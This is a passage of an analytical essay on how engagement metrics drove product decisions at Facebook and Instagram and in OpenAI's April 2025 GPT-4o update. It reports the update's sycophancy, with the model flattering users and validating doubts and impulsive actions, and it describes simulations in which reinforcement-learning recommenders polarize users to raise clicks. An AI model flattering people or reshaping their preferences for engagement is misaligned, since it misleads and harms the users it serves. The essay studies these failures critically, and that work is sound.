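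Several writers objected to how the Post presented the story. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* complains that the headline, which was about anger getting five points and a like getting one, hid that every emoji had the same weight. Techdirt also states that the 2018 cut applied only to anger, whereas Merrill and Oremus report that it applied to all the emoji. Wolfe (2021), in *If You Think Facebook Is Full of Dubious Outrage-Bait*, adds that people clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times. She quotes a commentator who concluded that "love" was about 25 times as important in deciding what people saw.

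People also clicked "like" 63 billion times a week. With each reaction weighted as five likes, "love" counted for as much as 55 billion likes and "angry" for about 2.1 billion, less than 2% of the total for the three. So Facebook was not promoting anger above affection across the feed as a whole. But the ranking formula scored each post separately, so a 10% chance of an angry reaction raised a post's score as much as a 50% chance of a like.

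The small total may also explain how Facebook could drop the signal without losing activity. Few posts drew many angry reactions, and those that did were disproportionately harmful, so the change affected little else. Dani Lever, a Facebook spokeswoman, told the Post that the company tries to reduce the distribution of content that creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions. Facebook began demoting such posts in April 2019, but the effects are not public.

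### Posts that users called bad for the world

In the earlier cases, reporters had either a condition set by an executive or a measured result, but not two versions of the same change to compare. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a case in which Facebook tested two versions and chose between them. Facebook had asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be called bad. It then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts.

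Facebook's first test reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in its summary, "which motivated us to try a different approach." The team then tested demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in the feed, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

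A weaker demotion can apply to more posts and still have less effect, because a demotion moves a post down only if the cut is larger than the post's lead over the next one. Suppose a bad post scores 1.00 and the posts below it score 0.85, 0.70 and 0.45. Halving its score to 0.50 moves it to third place, but cutting its score by a tenth, to 0.90, leaves it first.

The same arithmetic once made some of Facebook's stronger demotions ineffective. Merrill and Oremus report that the average post scored a few hundred, but that in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and some were as high as a billion. A post with a score of a billion would stay at the top of the feed even after its score was halved. An employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

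Roose and colleagues do not report how far sessions fell or how long the test ran. People may have valued the feed less without the demoted posts, even though users had called such posts bad for the world, or the fall may have been temporary. In the Facebook experiment that removed penalties for low-quality posts, users were more active after a month and less active after two years. A team that drops a strong demotion because of an early fall in sessions will not find out which explanation is true.

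Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that no change to the News Feed "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the people who talked to the Times had no authority to make decisions. His statement is compatible with the summary, in which the team wrote about sessions but did not claim that they were the only consideration.

Political considerations also stopped or limited some fixes, according to people who spoke to the Times. One would have notified users who had interacted with false news and sent them to a fact-check. Policy executives vetoed it because they feared most of the notifications would go to people who had shared stories from right-wing sites. Another demoted "hate bait", posts that break no rule but provoke many hateful comments. Facebook used it only in groups after the policy team found that applying it to pages would mainly affect right-wing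 publishers.

Guy Rosen, who ran the integrity division, disputed both accounts. He said that the notifications had worked less well than hoped, and that demoting pages for hateful comments could punish publishers for what their followers wrote or let opponents sabotage a page. An internal Facebook document supports the claim that politics entered such decisions. According to the document, Public Policy staff helped review significant News Feed launches, and these reviews often focused on the effects on politicians and major news sources.

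After the US election of November 2020, Zuckerberg agreed to a large change in Facebook's ranking, giving more weight to "news ecosystem quality", an internal score of publishers' journalism. The change made mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but Rosen said Facebook had never planned to make the change permanent.

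In the 2021 memo on polarization, Facebook defended making its emergency measures temporary by calling them "blunt instruments". It said that a limit on live videos that its software predicted might be about the election had also reduced the reach of ordinary, unrelated videos. Such errors are a drawback of harm reduction separate from any effect on engagement. Facebook kept some measures after the emergency, including a decision to stop recommending political groups.

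### Project Daisy

Instagram and Facebook also tested Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on a post from everyone except its author. The company announced the project in November 2019 and aimed to relieve the pressure teenagers felt about how many likes they got. In internal documents, staff also hoped the project would improve the company's reputation and show that it cared about well-being.

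Teenagers who had the change reported benefits for themselves and others, and likes became less important to them. Some users missed the counts because they relied on them to find posts worth their time. One said he might scroll past a meme without reading it, but would probably stop if he saw it had a hundred thousand likes. Facebook ran its test only in Australia. The table gives the effects on advertising, with the analysts' reported margin of error.

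| Metric | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% ± 0.9 | −0.23% ± 2.29 |
| Ad clicks | −0.92% ± 0.30 | −0.43% ± 0.31 |
| Ads shown in the feed | −0.06% ± 0.19 | −0.29% ± 0.27 |

Engagement also fell significantly on both services. The revenue loss on Instagram could have been between 0.1% and 1.9%. On Facebook, the interval runs from a loss of about 2.5% to a gain of about 2%, so the test could not show whether Daisy reduced revenue there.

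The research team tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram, but called the case for it "a judgment call". It cited the enthusiasm of policymakers, journalists and academics. It recommended against a launch on Facebook, where likes were not a top concern for users. Teenagers had responded similarly on both platforms, but they made up only about 5% of Facebook's users, and older people cared little about like counts.

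Staff planned to launch Daisy, which hid like counts, on Instagram in March 2020, then considered blocking the launch because it had missed commercial targets, including one for revenue. It appeared in May 2021 as a setting that users had to turn on. Instagram explained that people had found the change "beneficial for some, and annoying to others". The tests support that explanation, since users had disagreed about hiding likes. A setting that is off by default would also lose fewer ad clicks, and the documents do not show how much each motive mattered.

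### Take a Break

In 2021 Instagram offered teenagers another optional tool, Take a Break, which suggests a ten-minute pause once a session passes a set length. At first, users had to switch it on. The tool became important evidence in August 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, where California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of misleading the public about how addictive its services were. The trial later ended in a settlement.

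George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's well-being team from April 2022 to February 2023, looked into how many teenagers used the tool early in his time there. He testified that only two or three in every 1,000 regular teenage users did, with some figures as low as 0.165% (MLex, 2026). NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* describes an internal document shown at the trial that put use at 1.8% at one point. The reports do not explain the gap. The lowest figure counts teenagers who switched the tool on and then took the break, so the higher one may include people who only switched it on.

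Volichenko's team wanted the tool on by default. The team thought its managers would never agree to this for all teenagers, so it proposed the default only for 13-year-olds joining Instagram. Leadership refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*). Those metrics measure how long and how often people use Meta's products. He told the jury that people feared large declines in these metrics, which several levels of leadership would have had to report upwards and explain.

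In these accounts, Volichenko describes a feared loss but no A/B test that measured one. A test on a random sample of new 13-year-olds would have shown whether the fear was justified while putting only a few users' activity at risk. But teenagers' use mattered more to Instagram's leaders than their share of the audience would suggest, as Mosseri's 2022 performance review had shown.

Defaults make a large difference to whether teenagers use safety tools. Meta now turns on Take a Break automatically in Teen Accounts, introduced in late 2024, and users under 16 need a parent's consent to turn the protections off. Meta said in 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*, compared with the 0.2% who had chosen to use the tool. Part of the difference comes from the consent rule, and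 users who keep the reminder on can still dismiss it. Béjar, who also testified, said the tool had been "designed to fail" because most people never change such a setting and can snooze the reminder.

Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, pointed out in cross-examination that even a tiny percentage came to hundreds of thousands of teenagers. He also established that the tool did not suit everyone with a problem, since a person who opens the app many times a day for a few minutes at a time would never trigger a reminder. When he asked whether Meta's public account of the tool had been a sham, Volichenko answered, "No, it was accurate." He said the team had reached its goal, which he considered too modest.

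Mosseri testified that the reminders had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", and that he wished Instagram had fixed the tool sooner. In 2021 he had written that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on, but he confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed how few set them. He considered the low early use "entirely moot" after the 2024 change. Jason Slothouber, a lawyer for Colorado, replied that Meta had made that change only after the states sued in 2023. Mosseri also objected to the focus on a single feature when Instagram had launched many.

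### Which changes shipped

The table sets the decisions side by side.

| Change | Effect on harm | Effect on engagement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream MSI removed for civic and health posts | Less false content | Not reported | Launched, 2020 |
| Downstream MSI removed for most other posts | Not reported | No material loss of MSI allowed | Not launched in 2020 |
| Pages with copied viral posts demoted | Early results not significant, says Facebook | No loss of sessions predicted | Set aside, 2020 |
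| Lower weights for some emoji | Not reported | Not reported | Refused, 2019 |
| Angry reaction cut to zero | Less misinformation and graphic violence | None found | Launched, 2020 |
| Strong "bad for the world" demotion | Fewer objectionable posts | Fewer sessions | Replaced |
| Weak "bad for the world" demotion | Smaller reduction | No fall in sessions | Launched |
| Like counts hidden | Likes mattered less to teenagers | Engagement and ad clicks fell | Optional setting, 2021 |
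| Break reminder on by default | Not tested, as far as is known | Loss feared | Refused, then adopted in 2024 |

The two "bad for the world" tests are the best evidence that engagement decided the outcome. In both, the same team pursued the same aim with the same kind of prediction. Facebook shipped the version that did not lower sessions, and the team said it had changed course because sessions fell. Zuckerberg's condition on downstream MSI and Volichenko's testimony also suggest that engagement was decisive, but no measured loss is public in either case.

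Concern about engagement does not explain every rejected or abandoned change. Managers rejected separate emoji weights out of caution about judging emotions, and staff dropped the plan against copied viral posts although they had predicted no loss of sessions. Facebook was clearly willing to launch some fixes that lost it little engagement. But it shipped none of the lasting changes in the table at full strength soon after a test showed that the change lowered engagement. The 2018 MSI change reduced time spent, according to the Journal, but it was meant to raise other kinds of engagement.

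The evidence for this pattern is selective. Haugen had belonged to Facebook's civic integrity team, whose members saw the refusals first-hand. She copied more than 1,300 documents, which Gizmodo published in batches after outside experts helped review and redact them (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*). In Oakland, the states' lawyers chose their exhibits to win a case. Fixes that everyone accepted produce fewer angry memos and are of little use to a plaintiff. In 2021 Zuckerberg complained of a coordinated effort "to paint a false picture" of the company (Fortune, 2021), and Mosseri complained in court that lawyers and reporters take small pieces from much longer documents.

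The selection of documents may partly favour Meta. Volichenko testified that staff routinely marked sensitive documents as confidential legal communications, including "essentially anything that we wouldn’t want the public to see". The states accused Meta of using this protection to withhold evidence, and Meta's lawyers denied wrongdoing.

The selection matters less for individual decisions, because Stepanov and the "bad for the world" team were telling colleagues what had happened, and those colleagues could have corrected them. It matters a great deal for estimating how often Facebook refused a fix, which would require a complete list of proposals, with the effect of each on harm and sessions and whether it shipped. The leaked papers that Cameron and colleagues published include a timeline of Facebook's demotion experiments in the second half of 2020, which would be a better place to start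 than the cases that became news.

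## OpenAI's April 2025 ChatGPT update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default language model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Within a week of starting the withdrawal, OpenAI published its own account of the launch, whereas most of what outsiders know about Facebook's launch decisions comes from leaks and lawsuits. Training had made the model more flattering, and OpenAI decided to release it to everyone based partly on an A/B test.

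Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as a model's tendency to affirm a user's stance even when that conflicts with the facts or sound judgment. Some researchers also include excessive praise. OpenAI used the word broadly, saying that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

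### How OpenAI updated the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, reports that the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combine them into a single model.

The training has two main steps. Engineers first fine-tune the model on good answers written by people or by other models. Then they use reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, software rates them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Staff choose the signals and how much each one counts.

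A finished candidate then goes through four kinds of checks. The table shows how the April update did on each, according to OpenAI and the Times.

| Check | What staff looked at | April 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality on fixed test sets | Generally good |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
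| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, and answers on topics such as suicide | Among the best candidates |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022.

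### The new reward signal

The April update combined changes meant to improve the model's use of feedback, its memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave the reward signals.

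An invented example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. A user describes a poor business plan, and the model writes a candid reply and a flattering one. The primary signal rates them 0.8 and 0.6, and the thumbs signal rates them 0.5 and 0.8. If w is the share of the total that comes from thumbs,

total = (1 − w) × primary rating + w × thumbs rating

| Share from thumbs | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
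|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The flattering reply wins once w passes 0.4, and reinforcement learning then makes flattery more common.

Changes that pass separate tests can also fail when combined. Suppose w is 0.3, and a second change lets the model use remembered details about the user, adding 0.06 to the flattering reply's total. The candid reply still leads by 0.14 with the memory change alone and by 0.05 with the thumbs signal alone, but with both, the flattering reply wins by 0.01. OpenAI similarly explained that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that the combination may have made the model more sycophantic. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

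Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on people's preferences. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, it often increases after such training, because flaws in human feedback can lead a model to put agreement before accuracy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often each copy agreed with the user's opinions, protected the user's self-image, or abandoned a correct answer when the user objected.

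After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already scored at least 92% of what they scored after later preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The model OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 79.6% of the time after fine-tuning, 81.8% after preference training, and 93.5% after a further stage that rewarded verifiable answers.

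These results are good evidence that sycophancy can arise without any signal from users. They do less to explain the April 2025 update, because Yang and colleagues did not study GPT-4o or training on live feedback from a large user base. A model that is sycophantic before preference training can also become much more so when its developer changes the reward signals.

### The decision to launch

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's engineers created many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. A version called HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

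The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. OpenAI had to decide whether its testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back a model with good scores. It wrote that it launched the model because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and conceded that "this was the wrong call".

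The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if staff discussed the problem among themselves without making it a formal finding. If the Times is right, OpenAI overruled a specific complaint about behaviour that its own Model Spec discouraged, which is harder to defend than overruling vague unease. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the company's testers.

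The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward signal because training rewarded the kind of responses that earn a thumbs up, and the test then counted thumbs up. A model trained this way will tend to do better in the test whether its answers have improved or only become more flattering. Facebook had the same problem when it used MSI to judge a feed it ranked for MSI.

Choosing the most popular version can increase flattery even if no reward signal favours it, much as launches increased lost sleep in the earlier example. If popularity and flattery have a correlation of 0.3, the most popular of five versions will on average be about 0.35 standard deviations more flattering than the mean.

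### The rollback and the promised changes

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users complained immediately. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

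The restored version, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described its responses as more balanced, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback removed the newest source of flattery and probably left some of the older ones.

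OpenAI also promised to change its release process. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence was a rough measurement or a tester's judgment. Under this rule, the testers' unease could have stopped HH. OpenAI did not specify how strong such a concern has to be, so the rule still depends on whether managers are willing to give up a good test result. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests and sometimes offer an early version to volunteers. It had released this update without an announcement, and promised to announce subtle updates in future, along with their known limitations.

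### How the case differs from Facebook's

Facebook's managers also launched and kept changes that did well in tests while some staff worried about the effects. But changing a ranking weight directly affects only the order of posts. OpenAI uses reward weights in training, so changing one changes the model's parameters and the text it writes.

This difference also affects what an A/B test can detect. Facebook's tests could not show how publishers would react to a launch. But ChatGPT writes its own responses, and HH had become more flattering before the test began, so test users received flattery much like what everyone received after the launch. The test missed the problem because OpenAI's metrics counted flattery as success. A measure of sycophancy might have revealed it, but testing HH on more people would not have.

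ChatGPT users could also see the problem themselves and post screenshots of absurd compliments, whereas people whose feeds had become angrier could not see the calmer posts that had been replaced. This probably helped OpenAI act within days, while Facebook took more than two years to stop using downstream MSI for civic and health posts.

### Rare harms and return visits

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH cannot have caused them all, since it was the default for only a few days. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide, had begun in March, before the update, to talk to ChatGPT about suicide.

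OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people develop these conditions without using a chatbot, so the estimate does not show how many cases ChatGPT caused or made worse. An A/B test could help estimate that number. By the usual sample-size rule, detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.08%, or 80,000 more people, takes about 1.1 million users per group. OpenAI has enough users for such a test and can look for signs of distress in conversations without relying on surveys, but it was not yet searching conversations for these signs in the spring of 2025.

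By April 2025, OpenAI was treating daily and weekly return rates as an important measure of ChatGPT's success, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and found that those with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average the heaviest users. Heavy use may have harmed them, or troubled people may have turned to the chatbot more. In both cases, a team judged by return rates would count these users among its successes.

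### Engagement testing after the rollback

User preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before the thumbs signal, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025). Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two responses and asked which they preferred. OpenAI trained the model on the results, a method it called "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between the answers of two models. Schechner and colleagues report that some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. This history would help explain why GG was already sycophantic.

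After the rollback, OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less agreeable, and so many users objected that Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. According to Fortune (2026), 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o every day when OpenAI announced that it would retire it in February 2026. Many people apparently did like a flattering chatbot, as the A/B test had indicated.

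In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". A spokeswoman said OpenAI carefully balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement" and says it tracks return visits because they show that the product is useful. Zuckerberg argued similarly in court that people do more of something when it is valuable to them.

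Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its advertising plans, warned that the company was repeating Facebook's mistakes. OpenAI says it does not optimize for activity solely to earn advertising revenue. According to *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*, Hitzig's essay cited press reports for its claim that OpenAI already optimizes for daily users, probably by making the model more flattering. The essay is therefore weak evidence of what the company's tests reward.

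Forty-two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other chatbot firms in December 2025 about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI. Arizona's attorney general accused it of designing ChatGPT to maximize "compulsive use among minors" and of "embedding a trained tendency toward agreement", according to RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls and break reminders, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The states have not yet proved their allegations. If the lawsuits force OpenAI to hand over internal documents, they could show how much more often HH's test users came back, a number the company has not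 published.

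## Whether the firm's choices or the learned model cause the harm

In OpenAI's case, staff chose the reward signals, training on them produced a more flattering model, and managers launched it. One could blame any of these steps, and people disagree in a similar way about social media feeds. Some blame the firm, which picks the goal metric and the ranking weights. Some blame the learned prediction model, and Facebook executives have pointed to the service's users as the cause. Others think these causes do most of their harm in combination.

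### The firm

In her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), Haugen blamed the harm on "deliberate choices Facebook has made" and denied that it was "simply a matter of some social media users being angry or unstable".

According to the hearing transcript in Rev's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies*, Haugen said she didn't think Facebook had ever set out to make a destructive platform. She said its growth division constantly tries tiny changes to make the product grow, but works apart from the staff who study harm, so new growth projects regularly undo the integrity team's fixes. When a senator asked whether Zuckerberg was in effect the "algorithm designer in chief", she replied that at Facebook "the metrics make the decision. Unfortunately, that itself is a decision."

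This is an inside view of the selection loop, which can do harm that nobody intends, as the earlier example of lost sleep shows. The best direct evidence for Haugen's position comes from Facebook's change to the angry reaction. When Facebook cut the reaction's ranking weight to zero in 2020, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and no report of the change mentions a new prediction model.

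In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan traces several familiar problems to firms' choice of engagement as a target. Firms like to train on implicit feedback, such as whether someone keeps watching, because they have far more of it than of likes or survey answers. YouTube's researchers gave this reason in 2016 for training on watches. But people keep watching or swipe away by reflex. Someone may swipe past a doctor's advice on flu shots because she doesn't look like their idea of a doctor, then stay for an angry video that they later regret watching. The system records the angry video as a success and the doctor's video as a failure.

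YouTube's history also suggests that the metric shapes the harm. Until 2012, according to Narayanan, YouTube optimized for clicks, and video makers responded with misleading and sexualized thumbnails. YouTube then switched to expected watch time, so a click no longer counted if the viewer left at once. The switch changed both what the model predicted and what the firm counted, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the metric. Still, people at YouTube made both changes deliberately.

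Firms might keep choosing badly because of commercial pressure. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, Edelson compares feeds to cars, whose safest design is not always the most profitable.

The weights don't easily explain harm in a subject that none of them covers. Haugen told the senators that engagement ranking on Instagram could lead children from healthy recipes to posts promoting anorexia very quickly, and that Facebook's staff had recreated this. It could happen without anyone at Instagram writing a rule about food.

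### The learned model

A prediction model can sort people and posts into groups that its designers never defined. Narayanan explains this with a method from a public contest that Netflix started in 2006, in which researchers received 100 million film ratings and tried to predict others. In the winning approach, a program estimated a few hidden qualities for each film, and each viewer's taste for those qualities, so that together they reproduced the ratings. With enough ratings, such a program finds qualities that correspond to genres, even though it is given no genre labels.

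A learned model can also reconstruct more sensitive categories. Some Black Netflix users complained that the pictures advertising films to them showed minor Black characters. Netflix answered that it doesn't ask for users' race. Narayanan points out that the complaint and the answer can both be true, since viewing history can reveal something close to race. A model could identify people susceptible to diet posts in the same way, without anyone at the firm drawing up such a list.

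A model like the one X published only estimates how a user will respond to the next post. It may learn that a user is vulnerable, but its training doesn't reward making the user more vulnerable. Reinforcement learning, which several large firms have applied to recommendations, can reward this. A program tries out recommendations and learns which sequences bring the highest total reward, so it can learn to recommend posts that get fewer clicks now but lead to more later. If users' tastes respond to what they see, the program can get more clicks later by changing those tastes.

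In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this user tampering. They distinguish a system that could learn to do it from one that does. A system "exploits" user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make, with the same training, if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. They looked for this behaviour in a simulation.

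Their program recommends 30 posts to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user at first clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes this user gradually more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to 75%. They base that rule on studies of polarization and acknowledge that it greatly simplifies them.

A calculation shows why tampering is worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that each right-wing post multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1. Seven such posts are then enough to reach the limit, since 0.4 × 1.1⁷ is about 0.78.

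| Strategy | Expected clicks |
|---|---|
| 30 left-wing posts | 30 × 0.4 = 12 |
| 7 right-wing posts, then 23 left-wing posts | 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 ≈ 18 |

A system that looks only one post ahead would never show left-wing users the right-wing posts, because each gets a quarter of the clicks that a left-wing post would. The trained program mostly spent the first quarter of the session learning what these users liked and the second quarter showing them right-wing posts. It then got more clicks because the users' leanings had grown stronger. It tampered with every simulated user except the centrist.

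Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a program that planned ahead with a short-sighted one. They represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle, and made users in two parts of the circle easier to satisfy by making their choices less random. The short-sighted program pushed users' tastes in one direction, while the planner pushed them much harder and gathered them in a single region. The planner got more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71. But when the same posts were scored by users' original tastes, the planner got −0.08 and the short-sighted program 1.99, so the planner's users ended up engaging with posts that had not appealed to them at the start.

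Neither simulation is evidence that a real service does this. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their users. They also chose a simple learning method that is sure to find the best strategy eventually, a guarantee that the larger networks in commercial systems lack. Carroll and colleagues write that they chose a setup in which the planner would act on its incentive, and that nobody has measured how much manipulation of preferences occurs in practice. The two papers do show that the incentive exists wherever a system plans ahead, is rewarded for engagement and can shift tastes. YouTube's 2024 ranking system, which estimates how much satisfaction will follow a click, meets the first condition. Only YouTube can check whether its measure of satisfaction would rise if viewers' interests narrowed.

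### The people who use it

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president for global affairs, objected to the picture of users as victims of manipulative machines. In *You and the Algorithm*, Clegg (2021) wrote that technology companies should put people more firmly in charge. In the fuller text, which SmartCompany reprinted, he compares the feed to a dinner for which one partner buys the ingredients and the other cooks. Users supply the ingredients, he says, by choosing their friends, the Pages they follow and the groups they join, and the ranking system does the cooking.

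He argues that people responded to sensational stories long before Facebook, as newspaper editors know. Facebook demotes clickbait and miracle cures, and its advertisers do not want to appear beside hateful posts, as a 2020 boycott by well-known brands showed. He says the 2018 change to the feed cut the time people spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day, which a company determined to keep people scrolling would not have accepted.

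On politics, Clegg makes the historical argument that Facebook repeated in its 2021 memo on polarization, and supports it with research on nine countries over 40 years. He adds that polarization in the United States has risen most among the groups least likely to use social media. If old people who rarely go online have become more partisan, something other than a feed must have affected them.

He also cites a Stanford experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. They became less polarized on political issues, though they followed the news less and disliked the other party about as much as before. Clegg counts this among the mixed results. But because participants were assigned to give up Facebook, the effect on issues suggests that the service as a whole did make its users somewhat more polarized. The experiment can't show whether the ranking,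 the friends or the news on the service was responsible.

In an interview published in *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*, the technology journalist Casey Newton challenged Clegg on the sentence "Facebook's systems are not designed to reward provocative content", asking how it fitted with lists of the most engaging pages, which tended to be polarizing. Clegg accepted that Facebook needed to release more data on what was popular. Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* objects that his argument assumes everyone makes informed, rational decisions.

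Even if Clegg is largely right about users, their choices explain why two people on the same service see different feeds, but not why similar people see different feeds when the ranking changes, as they did in Facebook's 2018 test without engagement ranking. Clegg's analogy allows for the firm's influence, since the partner who cooks decides how much of each ingredient to use. Clegg writes that it is "Facebook's decision makers who set the parameters of the algorithms themselves".

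### How the causes combine

Narayanan thinks most of these disputes pose a false choice. In his view, effects such as negativity on Twitter arise from users and the algorithm together, but commentators blame either users for being too negative or the algorithm for favouring negativity. He supports this with a simulation of a post spreading through a network. Demoting the post so that each user was 10% less likely to see it hardly changed its reach, but a 20% reduction cut its reach tenfold.

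He does not give the numbers behind the simulation, but a threshold would produce this pattern. Suppose each person who sees a post passes it on to 1.2 others on average. A 10% cut lowers that to 1.08, and the post keeps spreading until it runs out of new people. A 20% cut lowers it to 0.96, and the chain dies out. The effect of a given demotion therefore depends on how readily people choose to reshare.

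The ranking formula similarly links the firm's weights to the model's predictions by multiplying them. In the earlier example, the friend's holiday photo has a 1% chance of a comment and the attack on a politician has a 4% chance. A crude model that can't tell which posts draw comments might give both the average chance, 2.5%. The table shows the scores under both models with comment weights of 1 and 10.

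| | Comment weight 1 | Comment weight 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Crude model | Photo 0.225, attack 0.085 | Photo 0.45, attack 0.31 |
| Accurate model | Photo 0.21, attack 0.10 | Photo 0.30, attack 0.46 |

The attack ranks first in only one of the four cases, when the firm uses the accurate model and a high weight on comments. With the crude model, raising that weight adds the same amount to both posts' scores, so their order stays the same. With the low weight, the accurate model predicts that the attack will draw comments, but those comments add too little to its score to put it first.

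An experiment could measure how much the weights and the prediction model each contribute to the harm. The firm would change only the weights for one group, only the model for another, and both for a third. It might then score the harm in each group's feed and get these invented results.

| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Crude model | 10 | 12 |
| Learned model | 11 | 20 |

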